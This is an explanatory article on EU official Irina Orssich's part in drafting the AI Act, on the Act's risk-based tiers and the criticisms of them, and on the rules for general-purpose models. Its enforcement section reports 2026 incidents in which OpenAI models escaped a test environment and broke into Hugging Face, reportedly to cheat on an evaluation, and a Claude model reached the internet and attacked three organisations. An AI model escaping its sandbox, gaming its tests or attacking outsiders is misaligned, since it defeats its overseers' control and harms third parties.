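# Irina Orssich on drafting and negotiating the EU AI Act

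## Who is Irina Orssich, and what part did she play in making the AI Act?

Irina Orssich is a German lawyer and an official of the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union. She led the Commission's AI policy team while it prepared the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI (formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), and has since worked on putting the law into practice. The Commission drafts almost every EU law before elected politicians vote on it, and the officials who do this seldom put their names to their work. But Orssich explained her work in public a few times between 2020 and 2025.

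According to Knowledge4Innovation's speaker profile, *Irina Orssich*, she studied law in Freiburg im Breisgau and European law in Saarbrücken, and passed the second state examination, which qualifies German lawyers to practise and to serve as judges, in Berlin. Before she worked on AI, she was a legal adviser on competition and on state aid, the EU's rules about government subsidies to companies, and held posts in audiovisual policy. *Irina Orssich*, a page from the Washington think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), also lists digital and regional development policy among her earlier fields.

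By March 2020 she was AI team leader in DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy, and she still had that title in June 2021. Undated profiles, evidently later, list her as Head of Sector for AI Policy. A sector is part of a unit, so a head of sector reports to a head of unit, who reports to a director, and the chain continues up to a commissioner.

Her present post is harder to establish. Head of sector is the best-supported title, but no source dated after 2025 supports it. OECD's *Irina Orssich* gives that title without a date and lists her as a member of two OECD expert groups, on AI incidents and on AI risk and accountability. The fullest recent description is in Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights*, the proceedings of a conference at Trier on 26 and 27 September 2024. In the introduction, Antje von Ungern-Sternberg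 writes that Orssich had long coordinated AI policy, first in DG CONNECT and then at the AI Office, which the Commission set up in 2024 to oversee the Act, and that she was now responsible for the Commission's implementation of it. The AI Office is part of DG CONNECT, so the two descriptions are consistent.

### From policy to proposal

An EU regulation starts as a Commission proposal. It then goes to two legislators, the directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states. The two are on an equal footing, according to *Artificial intelligence act*, a European Parliament briefing on the AI Act proposal. Each settles its own amendments, and because both must adopt the same text, their negotiators meet in closed sessions called trilogues, where the Commission helps them work towards a compromise. Commission officials therefore write the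 first draft of a law and also take part in the negotiations in which Parliament and the Council amend it.

On 17 June 2021, Orssich spoke online with Philippe Lorenz of Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin technology policy think tank, about how the AI Act began. The think tank's edited transcript, *Shaping the future of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), is the longest record of her views. It contains some errors, such as "permit" where she meant a "pyramid" of risk, so its exact wording is less reliable than its general meaning.

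Orssich dated the policy work on AI to 2018. By then the Commission had supported AI research for fifteen or twenty years, she said, and it had become clear that AI was one of the topics of the future. In her account, the Commission wanted a law because it wanted Europeans to use AI, and people would not happily use what they did not trust. Many were afraid, partly because of science fiction but also because they wondered what would happen to their data and whether a system would discriminate against them. Legal rules for the cases of real risk were meant to build trust, while research money, skills and data were meant to build what the Commission called excellence. She described trust and excellence as two sides of the same coin.

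That account omits that the Commission was not planning a new regulation in 2018. It asked a High-Level Expert Group, a panel of outside specialists, for ethics guidelines. It turned to binding rules after the group pointed out gaps in the law, civil society organisations demanded obligations and some companies asked for legal certainty. Gabriele Mazzini, then a Commission official, told Spence in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act* that the decision to regulate was made in 2019. Orssich's account is consistent with this. It explains why the Commission wanted trust, but that aim could as easily have led to guidelines.

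She herself worked largely with the national governments in those years. The Commission met their representatives regularly from June 2018, and a first coordinated plan followed in December 2018. Under the plan, each member state was to write an AI strategy that fitted with the others. Most had no strategy at that point, but she told Lorenz that most had adopted one by June 2021. Lorenz introduced her as the official responsible for this coordination.

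On 19 February 2020 the European Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a consultation document that set out options ahead of a proposal. It combined measures to streamline research and raise investment with policy options for a legal framework that would focus mainly on high-risk applications. It came with an online questionnaire that anyone could answer.

### Her remarks during the consultation

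Five weeks later, on 25 March 2020, Orssich spoke at a webinar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that belongs to ITIF. Much of Europe had just gone into lockdown. Chivot writes in *European AI Priorities Over The Next 6 Months* that Orssich began with how digital technology could help fight the virus, such as through 3D-printed masks and a faster search for treatments.

She then gave a timetable. The consultation would close on 31 May, and the Commission did not expect to extend it, though the crisis might change that. Stakeholder meetings, hearings and talks with experts would accompany it, with a large public event in mid-September. Meanwhile the Commission would update the coordinated plan with the member states, and in December it would present its proposals for a legal framework. In the end, the consultation ran until 14 June, and the proposal came out on 21 April 2021,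 four months late.

Orssich took no side on the voluntary label that the White Paper had suggested for AI below the high-risk threshold. A company could earn the label by accepting requirements that did not otherwise bind it. Magdalena Piech of Allegro, a Polish online marketplace, argued on the same panel that low-risk applications needed no further regulation and that self-regulation might be enough. Orssich said the Commission was waiting for input from the consultation, the High-Level Expert Group, and the organisations then trying out the assessment list in the group's ethics guidelines. The 2021 proposal contained no such label and only encouraged voluntary codes of conduct.

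The consultation had closed by her next appearance at the Center, on 15 July 2020, and she presented early results, which Chivot reports in *Is the EU's AI Policy Headed in the Right Direction?* Of 1,215 respondents, 3% found existing EU law sufficient and 33% wanted to change it. 43% wanted any new compulsory requirements to apply only to high-risk AI. About 85% favoured an assessment before a system reaches the market, and most wanted the rules to cover biometric tools, which recognise people by traits such as the face or voice.

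The European Commission published its own results two days later, and her figures are accurate. Slides by Scalzo (2021), a colleague in DG CONNECT, give the same total and the same 3% and 33%. Wahl (2020), in *Interim Report on Consultation of AI White Paper*, gives 42.5% for the limit to high-risk AI, which rounds to her 43%.

The July report's omissions matter more than the rounding. Asked whether Europe needed new law, the largest group of respondents, 42%, wanted a new regulatory framework, as Science|Business reported from the Commission's overview. Either Orssich or Chivot left out this figure, which is easy to confuse with the 43% from a different question. Another 30.6% doubted that compulsory rules should be limited to high-risk systems. The approach the Commission later chose therefore had more supporters than opponents in the consultation, but not a majority. The respondents chose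 to take part, so they were not a representative sample of the European public. Scalzo counts 406 citizens and 352 businesses among them, against 160 civil society bodies, 152 academic respondents and 73 public authorities.

Critics on the July panel mainly objected to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Renaud Vedel, who coordinated France's AI strategy, pointed out that it predates the current wave of AI, and warned that strict rules on personal data would hold European developers back while competitors elsewhere went ahead. Janne Elvelid of Facebook wanted regulation that supported AI's benefits rather than obstructing them. Panellists asked for a gradual approach, in line with the GDPR. Orssich answered that the Commission was looking for gaps in the many laws that already covered AI systems, and working to close them. She added that the Commission understood the need for a clear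 framework that would promote innovation and leave room for controlled testing.

Her answer in July 2020 was modest, and it could have described a few amendments to existing laws. Nine months later, the Commission proposed a separate regulation for AI. That was consistent with her answer, since a new law can fill gaps in old ones, but nobody could have told from her answer how large the remedy would be. She may not have known either, because the Commission had not yet finished analysing the responses or completed its impact assessment.

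### From proposal to law

After the proposal came out, Orssich explained it in an online lecture on 8 June 2021, part of the Digital Humanism series at TU Wien, Vienna's technical university. Erich Prem moderated and responded. TU Wien's announcement, *The New EU Proposal for AI Regulation* (2021), says that the proposal had already started an intense debate about its omissions and practicability. Her slides, Orssich (2021), set out the draft's levels of risk and the duties attached to each. The conversation with Lorenz took place nine days after the lecture.

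On both occasions she presented the regulation as part of a package with a policy communication and the revised coordinated plan. Lorenz asked why the press had covered only the regulation. Orssich said it was perhaps because "everybody likes to complain about these people in Brussels regulating again", and perhaps because a regulation lasts longer than a plan.

She told Lorenz that the outcome of the legislative process "might be something very different from what we were proposing", and she invited comments through an online consultation open until early August. The legislators did change the text a good deal during the negotiations. They added rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many products, and they banned emotion recognition in schools and workplaces. Mazzini traces that ban to the Parliament's position. Orssich's slides from June 2021 confirm that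 it was new, since they list emotion recognition among the systems that only require a notice to the people concerned.

The final trilogue took place in December 2023. Joanna Bryson, professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, says it lasted 37 hours and that Orssich was in the room. The Parliament adopted the agreed text in March 2024, the Council followed in May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

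### Who drafted the Act?

Three people who dealt with Orssich professionally describe her as involved in writing or negotiating the law. Lorenz introduced her in 2021 as "extensively involved" in the draft proposal. Von Ungern-Sternberg writes that she took part in the legislative process. Bryson says in the Trier volume that "I wasn't one of the heroes in the room" for the final trilogue, "unlike Irina Orssich".

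All three were hosts or fellow speakers, who tend to be generous, and Bryson by her own account was not there. But Bryson spoke directly after Orssich on the same panel, where a mistake would have been awkward, and her remark fits what the Commission's AI policy staff were doing at the time, so it is reasonable to accept it. It tells us little about how much influence Orssich had, because trilogues are closed and no public record shows what she argued for in this one.

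Mazzini is the person others name as an author of the proposal. The European Parliament's *Fears and regrets expressed by Gabriele Mazzini about the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a written question to the Commission, calls him the proposal's lead author, and IESE Insight, a business school magazine, calls him its chief architect. The European Angel Summit's profile *Gabriele Mazzini* is somewhat more restrained, saying that he co-authored the White Paper and "designed and co-drafted" the proposal, which implies that he drafted it with colleagues. Lexxion's *Tatjana Evas* describes Evas as a key member of the Commission's drafting and negotiating team, mainly responsible for technical requirements, standardisation, conformity assessment, market surveillance and cybersecurity.

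They worked under Kilian Gross, who became head of the unit for AI policy development and coordination in January 2020. ZEW's *CV of Kilian Gross* credits the White Paper and the proposal to the unit as a whole, and IAPP's *Kilian Gross* adds that the unit followed the negotiations until adoption. Orssich's hosts in 2020 and 2021 called her unit Technologies and Systems for Digitising Industry. Both names probably refer to the same unit, which was renamed, but this is an inference.

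Orssich probably led and coordinated policy work that included the drafting, and contributed to both the draft and the negotiations. Mazzini probably contributed more to the legal text of the proposal. Unlike Evas's profile, none of Orssich's published profiles credits her with particular articles or subjects. They describe her work in terms of coordination and the "regulatory and socio-economic aspects" of AI.

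Beyond that, nobody can safely credit a given clause, or the choice to sort AI by risk, to Orssich or any other single official. The commissioners adopt proposals as a body, and two of them, Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton, presented this one. Outsiders influenced it too. Bryson commented on the expert group's guidelines and on the White Paper, and says that Michael Schönstein, a German official, carried her papers into the negotiations and that Germany backed her recommendations. The Parliament and the Council then reworked the text. Mazzini, the reputed lead author, who left in July 2024, disowns part of the result. He complains that the two institutions "kept adding to it" and made it more complex and less certain.

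In 2021 Orssich spoke as a Commission official and said "we" throughout, so the reasons she gave are the Commission's in her phrasing, and may or may not be her own convictions. According to a footnote, the opinions in her chapter in the Trier volume are hers alone and not the Commission's official position, but the chapter contains few opinions. Its three pages summarise the law, the AI Office and the timetable. Her talk at the conference was broader. Judging by Bryson's references to it, she also described how the Commission had consulted the public.

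## How does she explain and defend the risk-based approach?

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do and puts heavier duties on the more dangerous ones. In her 2025 chapter for Raue and colleagues, Orssich describes the tiers, starting with the highest risk. Article 5 bans a small number of uses that she calls a clear threat to fundamental rights, including social scoring, several uses of biometrics, and AI that manipulates people to get round their free will. She calls the next tier, high-risk systems such as medical devices and recruitment software, the core of the law. Companies may sell these systems only after meeting a set of requirements and going through certification. Transparency duties apply to chatbots and deepfakes so that people know they are dealing with AI. All other systems, "the vast majority", face no additional obligations under the Act, though companies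 may adopt voluntary codes of conduct.

She slightly understates the obligations that apply to the lowest tier. When she wrote, Article 4 required everyone who supplied an AI system or used one at work to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, however harmless the system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, reduced this to a duty to support staff in learning about AI.

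The one reason the chapter gives for the design is that rules should be "commensurate to the risks" and go no further than necessary. This is the principle of proportionality, which the EU treaties apply to everything the Union does, and it limits the law as much as it justifies it. The tiers only determine how much the law requires of each system. Tobias Mahler, a law professor in Oslo who writes in the same volume, points out that sorting systems into tiers does not by itself make any of them safer.

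### Her explanations in 2021 and 2025

Orssich argued the case more fully in a Stiftung Neue Verantwortung conversation with Lorenz in June 2021, when the law was still a proposal. She said the Commission had chosen "to regulate use cases" that put safety or fundamental rights at risk, rather than regulate a whole technology. The new rules would address risks specific to AI and so help put into effect existing laws on data protection, consumer protection and discrimination.

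She explained the risk pyramid from the bottom up, starting with systems that recommend a book, a song or a film. "There's always a risk in life, but no serious risk", she said of this group. Next came chatbots, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, which sorts people by their physical traits. For these she wanted only a notice to the people concerned. She then described the high-risk systems at length. Lorenz moved on because time was short, and the bans at the top never came up. The proposal did include them; TU Wien's abstract of her lecture mentions a complete ban for specified types of application.

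By 2025 the outline of the tiers was the same, but their contents had changed. Emotion recognition had moved up. The adopted law bans it in schools and workplaces, with medical and safety exceptions, and treats it as high-risk wherever the ban does not apply. Biometric categorisation had also moved up, and the law now treats it as high-risk where it infers sensitive or protected characteristics and bans some forms of it. The high-risk list now includes the pricing of life and health insurance and systems meant to influence how people vote, neither of which Orssich had mentioned to Lorenz. Her chapter also covers the duty to make AI-generated content detectable, another addition from the negotiations.

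Orssich's chapter does not mention Article 6(3) of the adopted Act, the most important change for classification. The 2021 proposal treated every use on its high-risk list as high-risk, whereas the adopted article exempts some of them. The omission is understandable in so short a text, but a reader who relied on the chapter alone would think the list more rigid than it is.

### How a system becomes high-risk

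Classification starts from the system's intended purpose, which the European Commission's guidance defines as the use the provider intends and describes in its documentation. The provider is the company that develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current wording of Article 6, which sets out two ways a system can be classified as high-risk.

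A system must meet two conditions to be high-risk under the product route. It must be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Many systems fail one of these conditions, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) confirm that AI inside a regulated product is not automatically high-risk.

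The 2026 amendment narrowed this route. Systems that serve only convenience, user assistance, performance or quality control no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The European Union justified the change on the grounds that the old definition could make more systems high-risk than the risk-based approach warranted.

Orssich explained the product route to Lorenz with a car, which must pass tests before it goes on sale. AI in a car, aeroplane or machine would go through the existing test, with the new requirements added. The example shows the idea well but does not match the law. Cars and aircraft come under Section B of Annex I, where the Act leaves the detailed requirements to each sector's own legislation. In 2026 the legislators moved machinery there too, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, so none of her three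 products now falls directly under Articles 9 to 15. The medical device in her 2025 chapter is a better example.

The other route runs through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Only the uses named under each heading count. The Commission can add uses within these areas if they are at least as risky as those already listed, but it cannot add a new area on its own.

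A system on the list is exempt under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. It must also do one of four limited things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people by automatically evaluating personal traits such as performance or reliability. Providers decide for themselves whether a system qualifies, but they must write down their reasoning, register the system and show their assessment to the authorities on request.

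Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for a high-risk system:

- **Risk management (Article 9).** The provider looks for foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduces them until what remains is acceptable.
- **Data (Article 10).** The data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.
- **Records (Articles 11 and 12).** The provider documents how it built the system, and the system logs events automatically as it runs.
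- **Information (Article 13).** Whoever uses the system must be able to interpret its output. Orssich compared this to the leaflet that comes with pills.
- **Human oversight (Article 14).** People must be able to supervise the system effectively, in a way that suits the risk. A person can check a credit score, Orssich said, but cannot supervise a self-driving car in the same way, because people react too slowly.
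- **Performance (Article 15).** The system needs an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Before sale, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets all these requirements. An audience member asked Orssich what use a single check was for software that keeps changing. She replied that a significant change would require a new assessment, but that the first one could already allow for ways a self-learning system might develop.

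Lorenz worried that small firms could not cope with these duties. Orssich answered that small firms could not be exempt, since their systems carried the same risks. But she said the rules were meant to be slim. If all German cities wanted facial recognition in their streets, she said, the system would need one assessment for the whole European market, whereas the GDPR requires a separate one for every deployment. The AI Act does not replace the GDPR, however, so each city would still need to do the data protection assessment. The adopted law also bans the police from using such a system in real time, with listed exceptions.

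### Four systems compared

Suppose a company sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. Article 5 does not ban it, and no product law in Annex I covers it. But it is high-risk because Annex III lists systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The exemption does not apply, because ranking people on their personal qualities is profiling, and the ranking is meant to influence who gets the job.

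The Commission's draft guidelines on Article 6, published on 19 May 2026, are consistent with this. They treat tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as high-risk and extend the employment category to freelancers and platform workers, according to the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, notes that a tool that materially influences the decision is still high-risk when a recruiter makes the final choice. The provider would have to check, for example, whether its training data came mostly from past employees of one sex, and enable recruiters to understand and overrule a ranking. A tool that only removed duplicate applications could probably use the exemption, since that is a narrow procedural task. These duties do not apply yet, because the 2026 amendment postponed the duties for listed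 uses to December 2027.

A customer-service chatbot that answers questions about deliveries is not listed in Annex III. Its provider's main duty is to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine. If a bank used similar software to decide who was creditworthy, that chatbot would be high-risk. A spam filter has no listed use and no transparency duty, so it belongs in Orssich's "vast majority", although the GDPR still applies to personal data in the emails.

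Orssich's chapter lists social scoring among the banned uses without qualification, but Patricia García Majado, a legal researcher at the University of Oviedo, shows in Raue and colleagues that the ban depends on how the score affects people. It applies if the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to people's behaviour. A city would break the law if it scored residents on their library fines and moved those with the worst scores down the queue for housing. The ban would not cover an employer that rated staff on their work and treated them proportionately, but the employer's system would still be high-risk, because Annex III covers the evaluation of workers.

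### Mahler's objection: risk means several things

According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the law defines four levels of risk. Mahler finds only two risk-based distinctions in the legal text, one between high-risk systems and all others, and one between general-purpose models with systemic risk and those without it. "Limited" and "minimal" risk are not legal categories. He considers the four-level pyramid useful for explaining the Act, but not an accurate picture of it.

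Mahler's deeper objection is to the word "risk", which he counts 776 times in the Act and its annexes. Article 3 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Engineers can estimate that for a surgical robot, but nobody calculates the probability of an insult to human dignity in the same way. The meaning also shifts between articles. A system can be high-risk under Article 6, have an acceptable remaining risk under Article 9, and still "present a risk" that lets an authority intervene under Article 79. He would have preferred a neutral label such as "Category A systems".

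The complaint about labels applies to the Commission's website more than to Orssich's chapter, which never uses the terms "unacceptable", "limited" or "minimal" risk. She has not publicly answered the rest of his critique. A defender of the Act could say that the three articles apply at different stages. Article 6 classifies systems by their purpose, Article 9 concerns the danger that remains after the provider has taken precautions, and Article 79 covers problems that emerge later. On this reading, a system could be classed as high-risk, pass its checks and still prove faulty in use.

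That explains the shifting meanings, but not how the uses in Annex III were chosen. Mahler finds no risk tables or probability estimates behind the list, and concludes that the categories came from political negotiation. He considers this legitimate, but not the systematic method that the word "risk-based" suggests. In 2021, Orssich presented the list as the Commission's judgement rather than a calculation, speaking of fields "where we say the field is risky".

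### Ebers's objection: not risk-based enough

Martin Ebers, another legal scholar, supports risk-based regulation but argues that the Act does not fully follow this approach. He criticises it for considering the harm AI might do while largely ignoring the benefits. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer argue that benefits outweigh a risk. It is unclear whether the AI Act would let a provider defend a hard-to-explain diagnostic system on the grounds that it is more accurate than a transparent one.

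Orssich would reply that the Commission did this weighing when it drew the tiers. She said in 2021 that its objective was always "to strike the balance between innovation and obligations on companies". This answers only part of the criticism, since a burden on companies is not the same as a benefit lost to patients. The adopted law does better in one place, Article 7, which requires the Commission to consider a system's benefits before adding its use to Annex III. But Article 7 treats benefits as one factor among many, and Ebers wants them to count separately.

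He also thinks the evidence for the categories was thin. The Commission admitted that solid data on harm from AI were scarce, and it relied heavily on public consultation instead. Orssich's best defence is that the list can change. She told Lorenz that the technology was dynamic and that there might be risks "we just don't think of today". A regulator that waited for good data on discriminatory hiring tools would have to let the discrimination happen first, which is a fair argument for acting early. It is a weaker argument for keeping a use on the list once data exist, yet the Commission may remove a use only if it no longer poses any significant risk and the removal does not lower the overall level of protection.

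Ebers's remaining complaint is that the law classifies typical uses in advance instead of examining each system. A member of Orssich's audience made a similar point about healthcare, where the draft seemed to treat even fairly harmless applications as high-risk. She replied that the Commission could take something out if that was reasonable. The strongest answer to Ebers came from the legislators, not Orssich, when they then added the exemption in Article 6(3). He objects that providers must prove their own innocence. That is a real drawback, but a list usually lets companies tell which rules will apply before they build a system, which case-by-case assessment cannot do.

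### The objection from human rights

The rights advocates Leufer and Hidvegi, writing with Alessia Zornetta in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, contrast the Act with the GDPR's rights-based approach and argue that the move to a risk-based one weakens the protection of human rights. Each person holds rights regardless of how many others suffer, whereas risk categories invite trade-offs across society and may do little for someone whom a supposedly low-risk system treats unfairly. The American legal scholar Margot Kaminski, whom Mahler cites, argues that laws built on risk assessment also tend to neglect individual rights and ways to seek redress.

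Orssich told Lorenz that the Act leaves existing rights in place and gives people better means to use them. A person who suspected discrimination would still rely on discrimination law, but the authorities could now obtain the system's documentation and logs and pass them to a court or an equality body. The new rules would also apply before a system reached the market, while the GDPR depends largely on supervision afterwards.

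A Spanish case in García Majado's chapter supports the first part of this answer. A shop used facial recognition to keep out people a court had barred from entering. The GDPR stopped the shop, but the AI Act's ban on live biometric identification would not have, because it covers only law enforcement.

The answer is weaker for systems that are not classed as high-risk. Logs and a technical file are not required for them, so a person who complains about one has less evidence to use. Asked in 2021 why the draft did not demand transparency more widely, Orssich said that the Commission had not seen enough risk and that data protection law already covered most such cases. She also spoke as though public authorities would carry out the conformity assessments. For most uses in Annex III, however, providers assess their own systems, so the documents meant to help a victim come from the company the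 victim is complaining about.

The legislators made some concessions to the critics. Among other changes, they gave people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, and required some organisations to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using such systems. Orssich's 2025 chapter mentions neither, although both would have strengthened her case.

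## What has she said about general-purpose AI models and about rules beyond Europe?

The draft law that Orssich explained in 2021 had no separate rules for general-purpose AI models. She did not mention such models in her Stiftung Neue Verantwortung conversation with Lorenz that June, and nobody in the audience asked about them. The draft regulated particular uses of AI, so models with no single use did not fit easily into it. The same language model can write a poem, screen job applicants or help a criminal break into a computer. Even if the Commission had added new uses to the high-risk list, most of the duties would have fallen on the company selling a tool, such as one for recruitment, rather than the company that had trained the model inside it.

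Governments began discussing general-purpose AI in the Council in late 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The release made the subject hard to leave out of the Act. Six days later the Council adopted a position that covered general-purpose systems but left most of the detail for later. In June 2023 the Parliament went further and proposed duties for "foundation models", its name for much the same thing. That autumn France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules and suggested codes of conduct instead. The negotiators settled on two levels of duty in the final trilogue.

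### Her account of the model rules

Orssich covers the rules for general-purpose AI models in one paragraph of her 2025 chapter for Raue and colleagues. She writes that all such models have "light-touch transparency obligations" and that "very capable and impactful models" have further duties to manage risk. Codes of practice written with industry and experts set out the details, and an alert system allows quick intervention when new risks arise.

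Article 53 requires providers of all general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of their training content. "Transparency" describes most of these duties but not the copyright policy, which also concerns what content a provider may take. "Light-touch" is fair compared with the rules for high-risk systems, because no model has to pass a conformity assessment before release. Providers of open-source models are also exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

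Article 51 determines which models have the heavier duties. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model carries systemic risk if it is among the most advanced of its time or has an equivalent impact. Since that is hard to measure, the law adds a presumption, reproduced by activeMind.legal, that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

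A common rule of thumb is that training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). By that estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 6 × 10^24 operations to train on 10 trillion tokens, which is below the 10^25 threshold, and about 1.2 × 10^25 to train on 20 trillion, which is above it.

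Compute measures the effort that went into a model, not what the model can do. The law allows for this by letting a provider argue that its model is harmless despite crossing the threshold, and by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold as technology changes. Compute is useful because a company knows the figure early. According to Recital 112, reproduced by Hannes Snellman, training takes considerable planning, including allocating computing resources in advance. A provider must therefore notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will.

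Under Article 55, providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights among the risks. Orssich's phrase "management of risks" is accurate but barely conveys how different these dangers are from those of a biased recruitment tool.

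Her chapter refers to codes of practice in the future tense. The Commission published the code for general-purpose models in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies may legally refuse to sign, but they must then show that they comply in another way. Signing helps a company demonstrate compliance but does not give it the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

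Orssich describes the alert system as the centre of governance for general-purpose AI models, which overstates its role. Under Article 90, a scientific panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, and it can investigate without one. The panel gives the Commission outside expertise, but its voting rule is poorly suited to acting quickly. The Commission recruited 60 independent experts for the panel, according to its *AI Scientific Panel* page, and an alert needs a simple majority of members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, so 31 experts would have to agree if all the seats were filled.

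### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, which delayed the high-risk rules, did not change this timetable.

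The AI Office has a small staff for its job. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 people, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports 36 people in the evaluation unit. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, had earlier told the Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

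Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the EU sent the first requests for information in August 2026 to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, or about one company for each member of the safety team.

Two incidents that summer made the requests urgent. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Stan reports that the models did this to cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin,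 2026) relayed in October.

In November the Commission asked follow-up questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. As of 6 December it had not opened a formal investigation. Bloomberg's sources expected one that month or in January, while a spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

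The legal dispute is about whether the Act's exemptions for research cover the two escapes. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release from the definition of a general-purpose model, and that Article 2(8) exempts such work from the Act. Lawyers doubt that the Act applies because both escapes happened during tests, but Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

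Much depends on whether the models were already on the EU market. One of OpenAI's two models was its flagship, Sol. If a model was on the market when it escaped, its provider already had the duties in Article 55, and a failed test would be evidence of how well the provider was meeting them. An unreleased model is a harder case for the Commission. The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose to gather data, which hardly describes an accidental escape.

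The difficulty goes back to the pre-sale checks that Orssich defended in 2021 as being in "the spirit of product legislation". These checks work when the harm begins with the sale, as with a recruitment tool, but an AI agent can attack a company while its developer is still testing it. This criticism of the Act's design is not a position Orssich has taken on the two cases. Virkkunen has spoken for the Commission on them, and in October she called the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

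### What she has said about other countries

Orssich writes that the approach to general-purpose models took shape "in light of the global discussions", and gives the G7 principles and code of conduct as her example. The G7 published both texts on 30 October 2023, weeks before the final trilogue. In them, it asks developers of advanced AI to test for risks, reduce them, secure their models and report publicly on what the models can do. Article 55 makes much of this a legal duty. But the Parliament had proposed its own model rules in June, so the G7 texts cannot be the only source of that article. The Commission also helped to negotiate the G7 texts, so the EU and G7 rules probably influenced each other.

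She was interested in cooperation before these rules existed. At the March 2020 webinar that Chivot reported, she said it was key to keep the transatlantic dialogue going and look for ways Europe and the United States could complement each other.

She was more specific in June 2021, two days after the EU and the United States agreed to set up a joint Trade and Technology Council. Asked to characterise the American approach to regulation, she began with "To be seen". She said a lot was going on, including state laws on facial recognition, debates on ethical principles and guidelines for federal agencies, but that the United States was generally less inclined to regulate. A listener asked whether Washington saw Europe only as a useful junior ally. Orssich conceded that Europe was far behind on platforms such as Google and Facebook, but pointed to its strengths in robotics, mechanical engineering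 and education.

Lorenz finished by asking how she would explain to the Biden administration yet another European law that affected America's most valuable companies. She answered that companies would help write the European technical standards, and that the Commission wanted to work closely with the Americans on common standards so that firms on both sides could export without new barriers. Her answer was practical but avoided the political part of the question, since shared standards can make a law cheaper to obey but do not persuade a government that it is justified.

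Orssich's OECD profile lists two expert groups, one of them on AI incidents, and both deal with problems that the Act also covers. Countries can compare incidents only if they agree on what counts as one, and agreement can be slow. Bryson says in the Trier volume that national representatives apparently spent eleven of the twelve months they had for the OECD's AI principles arguing about the definition of AI. The Act later adopted a definition close to the OECD's. Orssich's membership of the expert groups is not evidence of what she argued for in them.

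### Will other countries copy the law?

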